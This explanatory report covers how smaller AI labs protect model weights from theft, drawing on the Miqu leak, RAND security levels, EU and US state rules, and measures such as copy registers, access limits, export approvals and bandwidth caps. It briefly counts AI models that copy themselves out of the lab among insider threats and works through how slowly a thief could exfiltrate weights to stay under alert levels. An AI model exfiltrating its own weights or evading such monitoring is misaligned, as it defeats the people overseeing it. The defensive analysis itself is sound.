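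RAND cites the Miqu and LLaMA leaks to support its claim that there have been one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of top models. It doesn't specify which case is arguable, but there is little evidence that Miqu was among the best models of its time. The Miqu leak is therefore more useful as an example of how weights leak than as an example of a dangerous model leaking.

Official counts of weight thefts also depend on definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The same passage treats leakage as a separate route, so the Miqu leak need not contradict it. The NovelAI case is harder to reconcile with the statement, because NovelAI's owner complained to GitHub after a data breach that the company's model was being distributed. The claim may hold for the large general-purpose models the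 report covers, but a small lab shouldn't take it to mean that nobody steals weights.

The objection is right about public safety but less convincing commercially, especially if Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium. It is also based on the model's value on the day of the leak, whereas Mistral had to decide how to protect the model when it gave customers copies. When Mistral finished training Miqu, the only model it had published was the far smaller Mistral 7B, so for some time those customers probably had a much better model than any the public could get from the company.

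On the available evidence, SL3 would have been excessive for safety, but it would have been a reasonable way to protect Mistral's commercial interests if the company expected to make much money from the model. Deciding after a leak is too late, so a lab needs a way to determine beforehand how much protection a model warrants.

### A way to decide

A lab can choose a level in four steps, subject to any minimum set by law or contract:

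1. Estimate what a stranger could do with the weights that published models don't already allow. If that includes serious harm to the public, treat the weights as critical.
2. Estimate how long secrecy will matter, which is until the planned release or until somebody else publishes an equally good model, whichever comes sooner.
3. List who would want the model during that time and could plausibly get it, including everyone who will have a copy.
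4. Choose the level that covers the most capable attacker on the list, and apply it to every copy.

A lab that hasn't tested its model for dangerous abilities can't complete the first step. RAND suggests that labs might protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. If the security level from the last step is too expensive, the lab can make fewer copies, refuse to share any or, if publication would not itself be dangerous, release the model sooner.

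During its preview in October 2026, Mistral Large 4 was due for release within weeks. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported on the first day that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and it published them two days after that date. A leak during the preview would have done Mistral little commercial harm, and the thief would not have had the final version because the model was still in training.

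Secrecy mattered more for safety, even over such a short period. Mistral monitored access to the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests. According to Journal du Net, it also planned a second, private API so that leading cybersecurity firms and state authorities could examine the model's cyberattack abilities before the public release. If they had found something alarming, Mistral could have postponed the release or trained the model further, but a leak would have made the existing weights public anyway.

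The likely attackers over those three weeks were an enthusiastic insider, a tester who wanted to be first, and an opportunistic hacker. A state had little reason to mount an expensive operation to steal a file it could download for free at the end of the month. SL2 plus the insider measures from SL3 would have been a sensible target. Giving the outside testers an API instead of the files was probably the most useful precaution, since it removed the route by which Miqu had leaked.

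After 29 October, nothing in the published files was secret. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, presents publication as an advantage to customers, because nobody can easily cut off access to a model that has been copied all over the internet. But news.at reports that selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, get access to a specialized variant. A thief who took that variant would gain whatever Mistral had added to the public model, so that addition needs its own assessment.

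Suppose a lab of 100 people sells access to a closed model and has no plans to release the weights. The weights may bring in most of the company's income, and keeping them secret matters until a free model is good enough for its customers. Competitors, criminals who might demand a ransom, and the lab's own staff all have a motive to steal them. That points to SL3, even if the model is harmless.

If the model could also give serious help to someone planning a large attack, the lab has to consider states as possible thieves, which means protecting the weights at SL4 or higher. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the harm could go beyond the thieves' own use of the model, because they could also redistribute it on a large scale without its safeguards. A lab that can't protect such a model should not hand out copies, and should think hard about whether to train it at all.

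Customers can also attract attackers that the model alone would not. Mistral signed an agreement with the French Ministry of Armed Forces in January 2026. A foreign intelligence service that has no interest in Large 4 may have a strong interest in a version adapted for the ministry, particularly if that version was trained on the ministry's data. A lab therefore needs to repeat the third step for every important customer.

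### How the answer changes with time

A weight file usually loses value as better models are published. Miqu lost much of its value within about four months, largely because of Mistral's own releases. A lab can judge a file's remaining value by comparing it with models people can already download, though the result can differ for each ability.

Large 4 illustrates this. In early results that Journal du Net reported, it trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, on a test of software development. On a test of legal work, however, it beat Kimi K3 and scored three times as high as the closed model GPT-6 Astra. If it had leaked during the preview, a thief who wanted help with programming could have done better with a free download, while one who wanted a legal assistant would have gained something. (Early results on a model still in training are weak evidence, but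 the general point doesn't depend on the exact scores.)

A lab should measure its lead on the abilities that make it worry about theft, rather than rely on an overall ranking. Suppose a closed model is nine months ahead of the best model with published weights at finding security flaws, and level with it in everything else. The lab has a safety reason to guard the weights closely for about nine months. After that, it can loosen its security unless it has commercial reasons not to.

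Attacks tend to get cheaper. RAND based its scores on what was feasible in 2024 and warned that they could change substantially. Language models were already automating spearphishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one victim. Attackers and defenders can now also run Large 4 without being monitored. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, argues that defenders need a model they own because they sometimes get little or no access to closed ones.

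Easier attacks also change what each level requires. RAND puts ordinary two-step logins at SL1 and hardware security keys, which resist phishing, at SL2. If new tools let amateurs reliably defeat ordinary two-step logins, then by RAND's method the keys belong at SL1. A lab that met SL1 in 2024 and changed nothing would no longer meet it. So a lab should repeat the assessment whenever attackers' tools improve noticeably or it trains a new model.

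Old weights become less valuable and harder to protect, so a lab has good reason to keep fewer copies in circulation. At least one customer's copy of Miqu still existed four months after training ended, when Mistral had moved on to better models. Asking customers to delete the old files would have taken almost no effort. It might not have stopped an employee who had already made a private copy, but it would have left fewer copies for anyone else to take.

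## What codes and laws require of a smaller developer

The European Union and three US states have rules that set a minimum for how some labs protect model weights. Whether the rules apply depends mainly on how much computation a developer used for training and, in the US, on how much it earns. None exempts a developer merely because it has few employees.

### Where the thresholds fall

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high.

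Today's rules on weight security would probably not have covered Miqu. Mistral made it from Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta trained on about two trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token, which puts Llama 2 at roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the EU threshold. To reach the threshold, Mistral would have had to train Miqu on about 22 trillion more tokens. It could hardly have done that in the ten weeks or so between the release of Llama 2 and the end of Miqu's training.

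Newer models get much closer. If each of the 3,800 processors that Mistral used for Large 4 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for recent chips, a training run on the full cluster would pass the EU threshold in about a month and the American one in about ten. Well-funded smaller labs are therefore likely to train models that fall between the two thresholds, and Large 4 may already be one of them.

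The EU threshold could still change. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the main European text on weight security. The independent experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

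### The EU's security commitment

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify what is adequate, but the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does so in some detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Mistral has signed the Code.

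Signatories first set a "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers their defenses should stop. It has to include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and anyone else the developer expects. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the lab. That is close to the criminal syndicates at RAND's SL3. The goal has to cover state attackers only if the developer expects them, given its models' current and probable future capabilities.

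The definition of insiders includes disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the lab, and it also covers accidental leaks. The employee who leaked Miqu does not fit neatly, because an "over-enthusiastic" person who posts a model on purpose is neither clearly hostile nor careless. A lab would still be unwise to leave such people out of its goal.

For stored weights, a signatory keeps a register of every device and location that holds an unreleased model, and sets up alerts for copying to machines it doesn't manage. It encrypts the files in storage and in transit, keeps the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It also restricts who can enter the data center. The Code lists confidential computing "as appropriate", although RAND assigns it to a security level one above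 the level meant for the attackers the Code describes.

The lab also has to authorize each person and piece of software that can reach the weights while the model is running, and recheck the list at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool reviews the software for flaws, and the lab hardens it, for example by limiting how fast data can leave it. The lab also has to limit how many people can get around these protections. RAND suggests maximum numbers for SL3, but the Code has none, so a small lab has to choose its own limit.

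The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, and training to help staff recognize and report insider threats. Signatories also test their defenses with simulated attacks, periodically check the integrity of their personnel, and have a security team respond to alerts. If they lack the expertise to judge their own security, they bring in outside reviewers.

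A signatory can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, for instance because of how the company is organized. It must then justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report also describes how far the lab's security follows international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study as an example.

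These terms would make it difficult to distribute a covered model the way Mistral distributed Miqu. The register has to account for all copies, presumably including those on customers' machines, and the lab would need an alert if somebody copied the files elsewhere. The background checks would help less, because a customer's staff are probably neither employees nor contractors of the lab.

If someone takes the weights, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of finding out. Mistral publicly confirmed the Miqu leak within about three days, so the deadline is realistic even for a small company.

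### When the commitment ends, and what it means for Mistral

The security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. For many smaller labs this exemption will matter more than any other part of the Code, since their closed models are often weaker than the best open-weight ones.

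The wording is harder to apply to a model like Mistral Large 4, which in its preview did better than an open-weight rival at legal work but worse at programming. The Code doesn't specify whether a model has to be inferior in every respect or only overall. Signatories are supposed to interpret its terms in light of systemic risk, so it probably makes sense to compare dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, in which case legal skill would matter little.

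If Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model and was not exempt, Mistral's signature committed it to protecting the weights until it published them. That commitment may continue for the specialized variant that Mistral gives to selected partners, because the Code compares individual versions of a model, and a variant that is better at cybersecurity than the public Large 4 is not inferior to it in the respect that matters most.

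### How far the allowance for small companies goes

The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. They can give less detail in their reports to the AI Office and make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would need a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations of their models.

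None of this relief extends to security, because the security commitment and its appendix contain no exception for small companies. Every company has to plan for the same attacker, one with ten professionals and €1 million. A small lab can substitute other measures, as any company can, but they have to work as well as the originals.

The possible fines are not small either. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the AI Office can impose up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €40 million, the ceiling is more than a third of a year's income. (The fines are for breaching the Act, not for failing to sign the Code.)

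### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and used it within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia questions about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

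The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many were smaller labs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview. She said they had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

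Thirty is at least twice the number of providers that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk duties. The Commission may be reading the rules more broadly, but the questions also covered copyright, which concerns providers of less advanced models too. A smaller lab should not assume that a regulator will overlook it.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws. Each applies to a "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which has to cover ten topics, including weight security.

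| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What it must contain on weights | How the developer approaches securing unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | How the developer approaches securing unreleased weights |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
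| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Each law's requirement on weights is a single line. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires the framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The line covers both insiders and outsiders but does not mention encryption, registers of copies or any particular attacker.

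A large developer also has to follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that neglects its duties under these laws faces no fine under those clauses.

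Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers do. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer assesses whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

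All three laws define reportable theft narrowly. Unauthorized copying of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a leak like Miqu's would not have counted even if the model had been large enough. The EU Code, by contrast, requires developers to report the theft itself.

The laws also do little about customers who hold a copy of a model's weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The company whose employee leaked Miqu would have had no duties under the New York law unless it trained very large models itself.

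### One lab at four sizes

Suppose that in 2028, when all these duties are in force, a lab of 80 people sells access to a closed model in the EU and all three states. The lab has signed the EU Code, and its model is better than any model available for download.

| Training computation | Revenue in the previous year | EU duties on weights | State duties on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $40 million | None, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
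| 3 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | Full security commitment | None |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Full security commitment | Report thefts that cause death or injury |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | Full security commitment | Also publish and follow security practices, with a yearly audit in Illinois |

This lab's duties change most at 10²⁵ operations, when it has to notify the Commission, set its Security Goal and put the measures in place. It also has to complete a wider safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. With 80 employees, it may qualify for the simplified reports, although the usual EU definition of a small company also limits turnover and assets. If another developer published the weights of a better model, the security commitment would no longer apply, but the lab's other duties would.

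The lab becomes a frontier developer in the three states as soon as it begins a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It then has to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it still doesn't have to describe how it protects its weights.

That duty starts only when revenue passes $500 million, and the laws count the revenue of companies that control the lab or share an owner with it. If a large corporation bought the lab, it could move from the third row to the fourth even if its own revenue didn't grow. The revenue test has no effect below 10²⁶ operations, so a lab with $600 million in revenue and a model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under these three laws.

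### Results or descriptions

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a result. A signatory's measures must meet its Security Goal, which has to cover the ten professionals with €1 million. A lab that worked through the whole list but remained an easy target for such a group would struggle to argue that it had kept its commitment. Still, the Code requires "appropriate" measures rather than a guarantee, so a successful theft would not by itself prove that a lab had violated the Code. A provider that hasn't signed only has to meet the Act's requirement of adequate protection, which doesn't specify an attacker.

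The state laws require developers to publish a description of their security and to be honest about it. A developer can be fined for falling short of what it promises, so the laws give it a reason to promise little. New York requires detail, which makes empty descriptions harder to defend. But all three states let developers redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity, so readers may not learn much. The Illinois auditor sees the unredacted version, but mainly checks whether the lab has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its security would stop a capable thief.

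### Should small firms have lighter duties?

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But it conceded that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

One argument for lighter duties on smaller developers is cost. Much security work, such as watching for alerts at night, is the same whatever the company's size, and a small lab has less income to pay for it. Strict rules could therefore push small developers out of the market and leave the most capable models to a few large companies. The other argument is that smaller labs usually have weaker models, whose theft adds little to what anyone can already download.

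One objection to lighter rules for small firms is that a stolen model does the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it. A thief who wants a dangerous capability will go to the lab that guards it least, so lighter security at small firms could draw attackers to them. Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the harm a stolen model could do. Two labs could own equally dangerous models, one earning $400 million and the other $600 million, and only the second would have to publish and follow a plan for protecting its weights. A young company can also raise billions from investors and spend them on training well before its sales reach $500 million.

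The reply is convincing for models that are better than anything available for download, but weak for the others. The EU's exemption follows that distinction, since it depends on how much a theft would add to what the public can already access, not on who made the model. The Code also relaxes roughly the right duties, since it lets small companies write shorter reports but still requires them to protect a dangerous model as well as a larger company would. The state thresholds are cruder, though a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may exclude most smaller labs with weaker models for now.

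The cost argument still applies even though the danger is real. An 80-person lab above the EU threshold has to withstand the same attackers as a company a hundred times its size. The Code offers such a lab help with outside evaluations but not with security.

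## Protecting weights inside a small company

A lab with a few dozen employees can make its weights much harder to steal without buying unusual equipment. It has to find all the copies, gather them in a few places, reduce the number of people who can read them, and then monitor and slow outgoing data. The order matters because limiting data leaving those places doesn't protect a copy on someone's laptop.

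Anthropic, a much larger company that develops Claude, published one of the more detailed public accounts of such measures in May 2025. It had added more than 100 controls as part of its work on ASL-3, its own standard for making weights hard for most attackers to steal. A small lab can't match all of them, but several of the most useful are cheap.

### List every copy

A lab usually has many more copies of a model than its staff remember. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A ten-week run that saves once a day leaves 70 checkpoints, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. Engineers then make quantized versions, backups and test copies. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers at AI labs still kept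 weights on their laptops.

An engineer can find most copies with a script that searches shared storage, cloud accounts and company laptops for very large files and for the formats that weights come in. The engineer then enters each copy in a register, with its location, its owner, who can read it, and a date for deleting it. For a lab of 60 people, the result might look like this:

| Copy | Why it exists | What to do with it |
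|---|---|---|
| Finished weights at 16 bits | All other versions come from it | Keep one copy and one backup |
| Checkpoints | Recovery after a crash | Delete all but a few when training ends |
| 4-bit version | Faster tests | Keep it under the same rules as the original |
| Copies on machines that serve customers | The API needs them | Erase them when a new model replaces the old one |
| Temporary copies on training machines | Programs load faster from a local disk | Erase them automatically when the job ends |
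| Copy on a researcher's laptop | Work while traveling | Delete it and offer remote access |

The first search probably takes one engineer a week or two. Keeping the register current is harder, since any new experiment can make it out of date. It helps if the software that saves checkpoints also adds them to the register.

The search will miss a memory stick in a drawer or a file in someone's private cloud account. It can also miss altered copies. Security tools often recognize a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, but quantizing a model changes the hash. A tool that looks only for the hash of the 16-bit original would not recognize the 4-bit version, which is easier to steal.

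### Move the copies to a few controlled stores

The next step is to keep the weights only in a few storage systems that encrypt the files, limit access to named accounts and record every access. A small lab may need only two, one for research and one for the machines that serve customers. The storage is inexpensive, but people who used to test a model on their own laptop will need time on a shared server.

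Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk or copies the data without the key. It doesn't protect them from a person or program with permission to read the file, because the system decrypts it for them. A lab should therefore keep the keys in a separate system, run by different people if it has enough staff.

Temporary copies are the usual weak point. When a job runs on 200 servers, each may save part or all of the model to its own disk, and a job that crashes may never delete these copies. Backups cause a similar problem, since a checkpoint that someone deleted in March may still be in February's backup.

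Laptops still need protection after the weights are moved off them, because they hold the logins to the system where the weights are stored. Anthropic lets its devices run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware. A lab whose researchers download new code every day may find that rule hard to follow. Requiring a physical security key for every login is much easier and stops most password theft.

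### Cut the number of people who can read them

In a new company, the whole technical staff often belongs to one group that can open everything, though most of them don't need to. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to the full weights. Someone who tests the model's answers only needs to run it, and a salesperson who gives demonstrations needs even less access.

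A lab can start by checking which accounts have opened the weight files in the past three months and removing access for the rest. Anyone who still needs access can ask for it again. The lab should set an expiry date for every new permission, so that access ends unless somebody renews it.

A list of who can access the weights has to include access through software. Suppose only five people can open the weights directly, but all 40 engineers can submit jobs to the training cluster, and each job runs under an account that can read the weights. Any of the 40 can then write a short program that copies the file, so all 40 belong on the list. Administrators who can give themselves permission also belong on it.

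The main drawback of limiting access to the weights is delay. If only five people have access and three are on vacation, an urgent repair may have to wait, so a very small lab shouldn't limit access to fewer than three or four people.

Shortening the list of people with access to weights matters because the other controls work poorly against the people on it. Anthropic's standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people with no access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard's scope. By that definition, a lab that cuts its list from 40 people to five has 35 fewer insiders outside the scope of a standard like Anthropic's.

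### Offer researchers an interface

Researchers will look for ways around the restrictions unless they have another way to work. The lab can run the model on protected machines and let staff send it prompts, as customers do through an API. RAND calls this kind of arrangement a copy-resistant interface. A lab that already sells access to its model has most of the software it needs, so an internal version may take only a few weeks to set up.

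Some research requires more than sending prompts to the model. To train the model further, a researcher can submit examples and settings to the system, which runs the training and saves the new weights in the store. To study the numbers inside the model, the researcher can run an analysis on the protected machines and take out only the results. People who design compression methods or fix the software that loads the weights may still need the weight file itself.

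Researchers will probably dislike this step most, because mistakes are harder to find in a program they can't watch closely. Thiergart warned that separating information as strictly as US government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. An internal interface is far less restrictive, but a small lab competing on speed will still lose some productivity.

The interface does not protect the weights if it lets people run any code and take out any amount of data, because a program can hide pieces of the weights in its results. Stealing the same amount of data through ordinary answers is much slower. A 1,000-token answer is about 4,000 bytes of text, so a thief would need about 12 million of them to match the size of Miqu's largest file. Limiting the output of each job therefore makes large thefts slow without hindering most research.

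### Require two people to approve an export

A lab sometimes has to copy weights out of the store, for instance to move a model to another data center. Under a two-person rule, nobody can make such a copy alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically.

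At a small lab, the request can be a short form that lists the file, the destination, the reason and the date somebody will delete the copy. After the second person approves the request, the system should send the file directly to that destination. If the requester can download the file instead, the approver has no control over where it goes next.

If a lab makes five exports a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 75 minutes a month. The rule also helps against outsiders, because an intruder who has stolen one employee's login still needs a second person to approve the export.

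An approval requirement is weaker when the approver agrees to everything out of habit, or when one administrator can switch off the system. The lab can rotate approvers and automatically notify the chief executive whenever someone changes the rules. Exceptions also build up over time. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

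A rule requiring two people to approve sharing a model would have made them agree on what to send the customer and when the customer should delete it. It might not have stopped the Miqu leak, though, since Mistral apparently meant to give customers the model.

### Log and limit what leaves

The storage system should record who opened each file, when, and how much data they moved. The lab should store these records where the people being logged can't edit them. Useful alerts are quite simple, such as one for a large read at an unusual hour or the first transfer to a new destination.

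A small lab can also plant a decoy, a large file named like its next model that nobody has any reason to open. Anthropic uses similar decoys, known as honeypots. Decoys suit a small team because they produce few false alarms, but they don't catch a careful employee who knows which file is real.

Logs help only if someone reads them in time, and without a limit Miqu's largest file can leave in minutes. With a cap of 1 megabit per second on everything that leaves the protected machines, the same transfer takes:

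48.8 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 1 million bits per second = 390,400 seconds, or about 4.5 days.

But a thief would choose a smaller version of the model. At one megabit per second, the smallest Miqu file, at 25.5 GB, takes just under 57 hours to transfer. A transfer that starts at six on a Friday evening ends before three on Monday morning, when a small office is empty. The lab should therefore base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing and the longest period when nobody is watching. At half a megabit per second, the same file would take 4.7 days.

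A cap of one megabit per second leaves plenty of room for text. It allows 125,000 bytes, or roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text, every second, far more than a few dozen researchers can read. A model's internal data is much larger. A Llama model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, each of which produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 1.3 MB per token, so sending the data for a single token would take more than ten seconds. Researchers therefore have to analyze this data inside the protected network.

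Weights copied to other data centers and answers sent to customers need separate exits with their own rules. The customer exit can have a higher limit if it carries only text from the API. The limits also have to cover the combined traffic from all machines. If 50 machines may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses all of them can take Miqu's largest file in a little over two hours.

A patient thief can stay below the alarm level. At a tenth of the 1-megabit cap, copying the 48.8 GB file would take 45 days, and the traffic might look like background noise. The lab should also track the monthly total of data each account and destination receives. Network limits do not prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

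In 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls, but expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. It said that setting the limits had already forced its staff to find out how data was leaving its systems. A small lab gets the same benefit, and should get it sooner because it has fewer systems.

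### How small Mistral was, and is

Mistral AI says it had its first employee on 5 June 2023 and its hundredth on 30 September 2024, so it probably had fewer than 100 employees when Miqu leaked in January 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, says the company had "just a few dozen" employees around March 2024. A year later it had 200, including 60 researchers.

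Mistral's latest figure for its headcount is 1,000, given at a conference in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). Its careers page still listed "800+" in June, but that figure is undated and probably old. *How many employees work at Mistral AI?*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates 1,019 employees for March 2026. That is close to Mistral's own number, but Revelio's figure of 95 for 2023 fits badly with "a few dozen" in early 2024.

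Mistral is therefore now at the upper end of the range for smaller labs, or just past it, but it was near the bottom when it distributed Miqu.

### The cost of watching around the clock

A week has 168 hours, and one person works about 40 of them. Keeping one person on duty at all times therefore takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If vacations, illness, training and handovers use up 30 percent of their time, the number rises to six.

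Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, including people in related roles. The table compares that share with the cost of constant security coverage.

| Employees | Six people as a share of staff | Security staff at 5.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 3 |
| 200 | 3% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 52 |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | 104 |

If a company of 60 followed Anthropic's example and put 5.2 percent of its staff on security, it would have three security staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes six, and those three would also have to maintain the stores, manage permissions and review software. A company needs about 115 employees before 5.2 percent comes to six people. At 2,000 employees, round-the-clock cover takes only about one in 17 of the security staff.

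Money becomes less of an obstacle as sales grow. If each of the six costs $150,000 a year, the team costs $900,000. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports that Mistral's annualized revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026. The team would have cost 4.5 percent of annualized revenue at the start of that year and about 0.2 percent at the end.

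It is cheaper to have alerts wake an on-call engineer at night, or to pay an outside company to watch them. The outside company's staff can see an account moving 30 GB at three in the morning, but they may not know whether it is a theft or a researcher working to a deadline, so they need the authority to block the transfer before asking about it.

Offices in different time zones also help. By March 2025 Mistral had offices in Paris, San Francisco and Singapore, whose working days together cover almost all of a weekday. Sharing shifts among them would reduce night work but not the total hours, and it would leave weekends uncovered.

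The cap on outgoing data saves the most staff time. Without it, somebody has to react within minutes to stop a transfer of the weights. A cap of half a megabit per second slows the transfer enough that a person who checks the alerts every morning, including weekends, has several chances to stop it. A small lab should set this cap before it tries to staff a night shift. It still needs a way to respond faster to other attacks, such as an intruder changing permissions or deleting logs.

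### Does being small help?

Access to weights is easier to control at a small company. A lab of 60 people can review every account in an afternoon, while a company of thousands has to rely on managers who may not know what their staff use. RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, allows at most 20 people to copy weights, and a small lab can get below that without reorganizing.

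A young company also has less legacy infrastructure, so it can require security keys from the first day instead of replacing password logins built up over a decade. Its systems may already be simple, too. Thiergart argued that every added complication gives attackers another way in, and that the highest security level will require much simpler systems.

The strongest counterargument is that small companies don't separate duties. Mensch told Goldman that he had kept coding and doing research for "four or five months" as chief executive. That is normal in a startup, but it means senior people have broad technical permissions and little time to guard them. One engineer may also set the access rules, approve exports and read the logs, so an attacker who takes over that engineer's account gets past all three controls.

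Independent review is also hard to arrange. If only two people understand the storage system, they have to check each other's work, and they may be close friends. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A small lab could do the same, but a person should still approve any change to the software that protects the weights.

Growth can also quickly cancel the advantages of being small. Mistral went from 200 employees to 1,000 in about 14 months. Access rules that are reasonable for 30 people who share an office can let in hundreds of strangers if nobody changes them. A lab should set up access groups and expiry dates for permissions while it is small, when that takes days rather than months.

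A small lab can restrict access to its weights more easily than a large company can, but it is less able to detect and stop an attack. It should therefore put most of its effort into limiting how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can read them.

### How well labs do this in practice

There is little public evidence of how well AI labs protect their weights. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. She said this was her own estimate, since labs don't publish such ratings. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which campaigns for much stronger security and so has some reason to stress the gaps, but she also talks to the companies. Her estimate does not cover smaller labs, which have less money for the same work.

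She also mentioned an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which many in the industry regard as a leader in security. The case involved documents, not weights, but it shows that a large security team can fail to stop an insider. The 2022 break-in at NovelAI's developer is still the most relevant incident for a small company, because the intruder took a model from the developer itself.

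In September 2026, the job board of a16z, one of Mistral's investors, listed an opening at Mistral for an engineer in security compliance, the work of showing that a company follows security rules. This is weak evidence about security at Mistral, because one listing doesn't show how many security staff the company already has.

### What a cloud provider can supply

Many small labs rent computers from a cloud provider, which takes over much of the work they are least able to do themselves. The provider guards the building, replaces broken machines, and has staff on duty at night. It also sells encrypted storage, access logs, and secure key storage, which a lab can switch on without building them itself.

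A cloud provider enforces the access rules the lab sets. If the lab lets 40 people read the weights, the provider's system will admit all 40, along with anyone who steals one of their logins. The provider can't tell whether a permitted download is part of someone's job. A careless setting can also let someone bypass a cap on outgoing data. On many cloud services, an administrator can share stored files with another customer's account, and the copy then never passes through the lab's own network, so the lab has to block that route separately.

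The provider's own staff are a further risk. Anthropic has committed to protecting its weights from corporate espionage teams. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this includes such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether Anthropic meets this commitment is disputed, but a lab should decide whether it trusts the companies that host its weights, particularly when they develop competing models.

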